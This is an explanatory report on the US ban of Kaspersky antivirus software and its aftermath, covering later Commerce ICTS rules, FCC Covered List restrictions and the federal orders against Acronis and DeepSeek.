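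Pango was probably right that many customers would have ignored a request to install something. Its warning that they would be left unprotected is weaker, because Windows includes an antivirus program that normally takes over when no other is running. The ban required Kaspersky to stop supplying its own products but not to install another company's, so it could have removed its software and let customers choose a replacement.

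### What the switch showed about updates

Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, cited the episode as proof that Kaspersky "had total control of your machine", according to Xataka On's *Kaspersky Installs a New Antivirus Software on Its Users’ Computers Without Warning*. He was largely right on the technical point. In under two weeks, Kaspersky used its ordinary update system to delete its own security program from a large number of private computers and install another company's, without the owners having to click anything.

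Three months earlier, BIS had argued that Kaspersky could use the same access to install malicious tools. The UltraAV switch showed that this was technically possible. People noticed UltraAV because it had a name, an icon and a window, but they would have had much more trouble noticing a small hidden change to a program they already trusted.

Neither the switch nor the complaints about it are evidence that Russia misused the software. Kaspersky installed an American company's product, under a deal both companies had announced, because a US government order was forcing it out of the market. Users complained about consent, crashes and a brand they did not know. The switch also has no bearing on Russia's ability to give Kaspersky orders, which was the basis of the department's case.

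### Use after the deadline

The best public measurements of who kept using Kaspersky come from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' cybersecurity. Its researchers look for internet addresses that contact Kaspersky's update servers and match those addresses to organisations. In *The Impact of the Kaspersky Ban*, Umbelino and Olcott counted 2,540 American organisations that appeared to use the products in the summer of 2024. They also found signs of use at 238 of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue, and at several federal agencies, despite the federal ban.

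Umbelino and Olcott checked again after the deadline. *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban* reports that by 30 November 2024, 58 per cent of the American organisations they had seen contacting Kaspersky's servers earlier in the year had apparently stopped. More than 1,000 were still contacting the servers, including 19 government agencies. The researchers do not say how many of the 19 were federal. State and local agencies and private companies could lawfully keep the software.

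These counts do not prove that Kaspersky broke the ban, because a connection to an update server does not show that the server sent anything back. An abandoned copy may keep requesting updates it never receives. Some of the traffic may come from security researchers studying the servers. The method also misses some users, and the American totals exclude households, which made up most of the people who moved to UltraAV. A search found no more recent count.

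It is also hard to say how much of the decline the ban caused. Worldwide, the number of organisations contacting the servers fell from nearly 22,000 in April 2024 to about 8,000 in November, and Umbelino and Olcott attribute much of this to the American ban. But use fell by 69 per cent in Germany, where the government had only warned against the software, and by 58 per cent in the United States. The researchers suggest that the ban may have frightened customers abroad, but their evidence is mainly the timing, and they had no comparable group of customers that the ban could not have influenced. A change in how Kaspersky distributes its updates could also have lowered the count.

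Other governments have mostly confined their restrictions to their own systems. Canada, Britain and Italy restricted official use of Kaspersky products before the American decision. In February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal government bodies to remove them by 1 April. Like the American directive of 2017, the Australian order left households and private companies free to buy the software.

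### Legal challenge and enforcement

Kaspersky said in June 2024 that it would pursue its legal options against the Commerce Department's measures, The Record reported. In its 18 July statement, the company objected to the ban but said it was complying. It did not mention a lawsuit, so it is unclear whether it sued later.

A challenge to the 2024 determination would raise different questions from the suits Kaspersky lost in 2018. The appeals court had compared the earlier ban on federal agencies using its software to a customer switching suppliers. That comparison does not fit the 2024 ban, which stopped other people from buying the software. The rules on proof and classified evidence would still make the case difficult for Kaspersky.

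The bureau's web page on the prohibition explains the rules and offers guides to removing the software, but it mentions no penalty against anyone. The page is a guide for customers and sellers, so the department could have penalised a reseller without recording it there.

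## Use of the power after the Kaspersky case, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, five years after Executive Order 13873, the Commerce Department carried a review under the order through to a binding result for the first time. The Kaspersky ban was the "first use" of the order only in this narrow sense, because the department had been issuing subpoenas under it for years. According to Hickey's *BIS Issues First ICTS Ban Prohibiting Sales and Updates to Kaspersky Products*, the department had publicly confirmed several investigations since 2019 but had published no determination or restriction before the ban.

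Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products* called the decision a blueprint for later cases and a warning to American companies with Russian or Chinese suppliers. The government already kept equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and similar companies out of its own supply chain, and Morrison Foerster suggested that users of such equipment should consider whether their suppliers might be next.

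Those suppliers could learn from the case that a review is slow. Almost 34 months passed between the Justice Department's referral and the announcement of the ban, and Kaspersky kept selling throughout. The suppliers could also learn that outside audits and local data storage may not prevent a ban if a company's engineers remain in an adversary's country. BIS kept its detailed assessment confidential, so they have to guess which measures it would have accepted.

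### The December 2024 rule

The U.S. Department of Commerce revised the 2021 review procedure in December 2024, and the changes took effect on 4 February 2025. The 180-day limit used to run from the start of a review, and companies complained that they could not tell when that was. It now runs from the day the department serves an initial determination, and the Secretary can extend it at will. The investigation before then has no deadline. Kaspersky's case would have exceeded even this looser limit, because Raimondo signed the final determination 253 days after the department served the initial one.

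A company still has 30 days to reply, and can now ask for up to 30 more. Kaspersky had 90 days, so the next company may have less time. The reply is also limited to 50 pages unless the Secretary agrees to more. The department must now explain the factual basis for its proposed decision in the initial determination, though it still leaves out classified information.

Other agencies have less power to delay a final determination. The Secretary now presumes an agency agrees unless it objects within 14 days, and the objection must come from a deputy secretary or an official of equivalent rank.

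The department also dropped the thresholds that had limited some categories to products with more than a million American users or sales, or with records on more than a million Americans. It reasoned that data about a few people with access to government secrets could matter more than data about many more people without it. It did not expect the change to increase the number of reviews, because each review so far had covered a single supplier's products as a whole.

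The most important change for a company in Kaspersky's position may be in how the Secretary chooses a remedy. The 2021 rules gave the Secretary discretion to choose the "least restrictive means" of dealing with a risk. The new rules let the Secretary order any remedy he or she considers necessary, and the department noted that the executive order had never required the mildest one. When reviewing internet-connected software, the Secretary may still consider whether outsiders audit it regularly and can verify its safeguards. Kaspersky offered that kind of arrangement, so such an offer remains relevant but does not guarantee any particular outcome.

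Many companies had asked for licences or advance clearance so that they could find out whether a purchase was safe before making it. The department adopted neither and declined to create an appeal process, although the Secretary can reconsider a decision if circumstances change.

### A rule for a whole class of products

A company-by-company review works best when the danger comes from one supplier. A modern car contains electronics and code from many suppliers, and investigating each in turn could take decades at the pace of the Kaspersky case.

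In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule for connected vehicles, which exchange data with outside networks. The U.S. Department of Commerce published the final version on 16 January 2025, and it took effect on 17 March. The rule prohibits the sale or import of vehicles with certain hardware or software from suppliers under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction, according to Swanson, in *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*. As published, the software restrictions begin with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030, which gives manufacturers time to replace suppliers.

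The Kaspersky ban was based on findings about one company, which could dispute them and offer remedies before the decision became final. For the vehicle rule, BIS instead found a risk in "classes of transactions". Manufacturers could comment on the draft, but a supplier does not receive an initial determination about itself that it can contest before the restrictions apply. The rule therefore covers suppliers that nobody has investigated, including some that may pose little danger. It also shifts much of the work to the car industry. A retailer could comply with the Kaspersky ban by checking for one company's products, but a carmaker has to find out who wrote the code in a component it may have bought through several other companies.

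Kaspersky appears to be the only company that the department has banned under the order. A BIS web page from November 2025 describes the case as OICTS's first final determination. FTI Consulting's undated guide *Navigating ICTS Compliance Under Heightened Scrutiny* lists the antivirus ban, the vehicle rule and requirements for cloud infrastructure providers among the main actions to date, and names no other company. Neither source is a complete record, but the department must publish a notice of every prohibition in the Federal Register, so a second ban would be hard to miss. It does not have to publish every initial determination or every agreement that lets a company keep selling, so other reviews may have begun or ended without the public knowing.

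The department also considered a class-wide rule for drones. It asked for public comments on possible restrictions in January 2025, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), not the department, brought in a ban that December.

### Restrictions by other agencies

By 2026, several agencies were restricting foreign technology under different laws. News reports tend to call all of these measures bans, but some apply to the whole American market and others only to the government's own systems:

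| Measure | Legal basis | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky ban, 2024 | Executive Order 13873 | Kaspersky, resellers and companies that build in its code |
| Connected-vehicle rule, 2025 | Executive Order 13873 | Vehicle manufacturers and importers |
| Restrictions on foreign-made drones and routers, 2025 and 2026 | Telecommunications law, through the FCC's Covered List | Manufacturers, importers and sellers |
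| Acronis orders, 2025 and 2026 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Intelligence and civilian agencies, and their contractors |
| DeepSeek order, 2026 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Civilian agencies and their contractors |

A household can therefore still buy Acronis's backup software or use DeepSeek's chatbot, but it cannot buy a new subscription to Kaspersky's antivirus.

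#### The FCC's Covered List

The FCC's Covered List, kept under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, names equipment and services that the government considers a national security risk. Most devices that transmit by radio need FCC approval before they can be sold in the United States, and the Secure Equipment Act of 2021 required the commission to stop approving equipment on the list. The FCC can therefore keep a new device off the US market by listing it.

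The FCC used this power against foreign-made drones in December 2025 and new foreign-made routers in March 2026, according to *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Both restrictions apply to foreign production in general, so in principle they cover products made in allied countries as well as in China. The FCC did not withdraw its approvals for existing models.

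On 26 June 2026 it tightened its restrictions on companies that it had listed by 2024, among them Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and Kaspersky. It barred imports of virtually all their equipment, including models it had approved before listing the companies. Owners may keep equipment they already have. The change probably matters little to Kaspersky, which mainly sells software and had already lost the US market for it.

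In August 2026 the lawyer Peter Jeydel argued in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC was pushing the Commerce Department aside, and that the FCC's rules raised serious questions about the purpose and future of OICTS. The FCC's restrictions on drones and routers support his argument, since both products also fall within the ICTS rules and the FCC did not investigate each manufacturer as the Commerce Department had investigated Kaspersky. In June, FDD had described a similar shift more approvingly. It wrote that the FCC had become a key national security agency while the Commerce Department was loosening export controls, and urged the FCC to go further.

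Kaspersky's history is a good reason to doubt that the FCC can replace OICTS. The company kept selling antivirus software to American households for more than two years after the FCC listed its security products. The FCC's main power is to approve equipment, and an antivirus download doesn't need that approval. Commerce could stop both the sales and the updates. OICTS therefore still has a distinct role in software and online services, if the department chooses to pursue it.

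#### Orders for federal systems: Acronis and DeepSeek

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 grew out of the 2017 directive against Kaspersky, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. It gave the government a standing procedure for removing a supplier from federal systems, so Congress would not need to pass a statute each time. A council of several agencies examines the supplier and recommends what to do. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for military ones and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

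The first exclusion order under FASCSA came almost seven years after the act passed. The Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software, effective 11 July 2025, and published the order that September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

DHS followed with an order for civilian agencies, which Wiley's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (2026) describes. DHS dated the order 31 July 2026 but published it only on 30 October. Agencies must stop buying Acronis products at once and remove them by 27 January 2027, 180 days after the July date. They had 60 days to request exceptions, which ended a month before publication. The order also covers systems that contractors run for an agency. New civilian contracts bar contractors from supplying Acronis products or using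 them to do the work, while older contracts do so only if the agency amends them.

DHS's reasoning resembles the technical part of the Kaspersky case. Acronis's tools have root access, which lets them see and change a great deal on the systems they protect. The two companies' links to Russia differ, however. CNews' *Бегство из России не помогло* ("Flight from Russia did not help", 2026) reports that Acronis left Russia in early 2022 and later passed to a Swedish buyer. Acronis went much further than Kaspersky had offered to go and still lost its federal customers, although officials had been examining its Russian ties across several administrations, according to DiMolfetta's *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny* (2026). This may discourage other suppliers from paying to leave Russia.

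On 20 October 2026, DHS disclosed a months-old order against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them, along with other companies' products built on its models. The order does not apply to national security systems. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates the Homeland Security secretary's letter to 26 June, while *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that quotes the order, gives the original release date as 24 July. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also places the order in July.

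Secretary Markwayne Mullin cited DeepSeek's servers in China, Chinese laws that give the state access to company data, and the possibility that the models themselves contain malware. As Johnson points out, some of the privacy concerns would apply to American AI models too. The worry about data depends on how an agency uses DeepSeek. The company's own app sends prompts to its servers, but DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numerical values that make a model work, so an agency can run a copy on its own computers without sending DeepSeek anything. In that case, malware and other hidden flaws matter more.

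The ICTS rules could apply to private users of Chinese AI models. They list artificial intelligence among eleven critical and emerging technologies, and the 2021 version already covered it. DHS relied on procurement law instead, and neither Johnson nor Bot Mutiny reports any official proposal to use the ICTS rules against Chinese models. A ban like the one on Kaspersky would have less effect on these models, because a downloaded model keeps working without its developer's help.

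### The objection from an open internet

Most of these measures treat a supplier's home country as a large part of the risk. Critics object that this damages an open internet, where people can choose software and services from anywhere. The Internet Governance Project's warning about copycat bans on American software applies here too. If many governments imposed such bans, users might be able to buy only from their own country and its allies. American companies would have a lot to lose, because they sell so much software abroad. Bot Mutiny reports a related complaint from China's government after the DeepSeek order, when a foreign ministry spokesperson said that Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security".

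In comments on the 2021 rules, American businesses similarly objected that the definition of an adversary-controlled company could include their own subsidiaries in China. The U.S. Department of Commerce kept the definition because such a subsidiary might have to obey Chinese orders, but clarified that employing Chinese or Russian nationals would not by itself trigger a review. It also stressed that the Secretary must separately find an undue or unacceptable risk.

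That reply is only partly convincing because the two tests overlap. In Kaspersky's case, Russian jurisdiction was also a major reason the risk was unacceptable.

The better security argument is that if officials wait for proof that a supplier has misused its access, the proof may be an attack through software that thousands of organisations already run. Russia and China also restrict foreign software and websites, so American restraint might not keep their markets open. The case for acting early is strong for security software whose developers have to obey the FSB. It is much weaker for a router made in an allied country, where no hostile government can give the manufacturer orders.

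The Commerce Department estimated that the ICTS rules would cost businesses between $238 million and $20.3 billion a year. It called the benefits "incalculable" because nobody can predict which attacks the rules will prevent.
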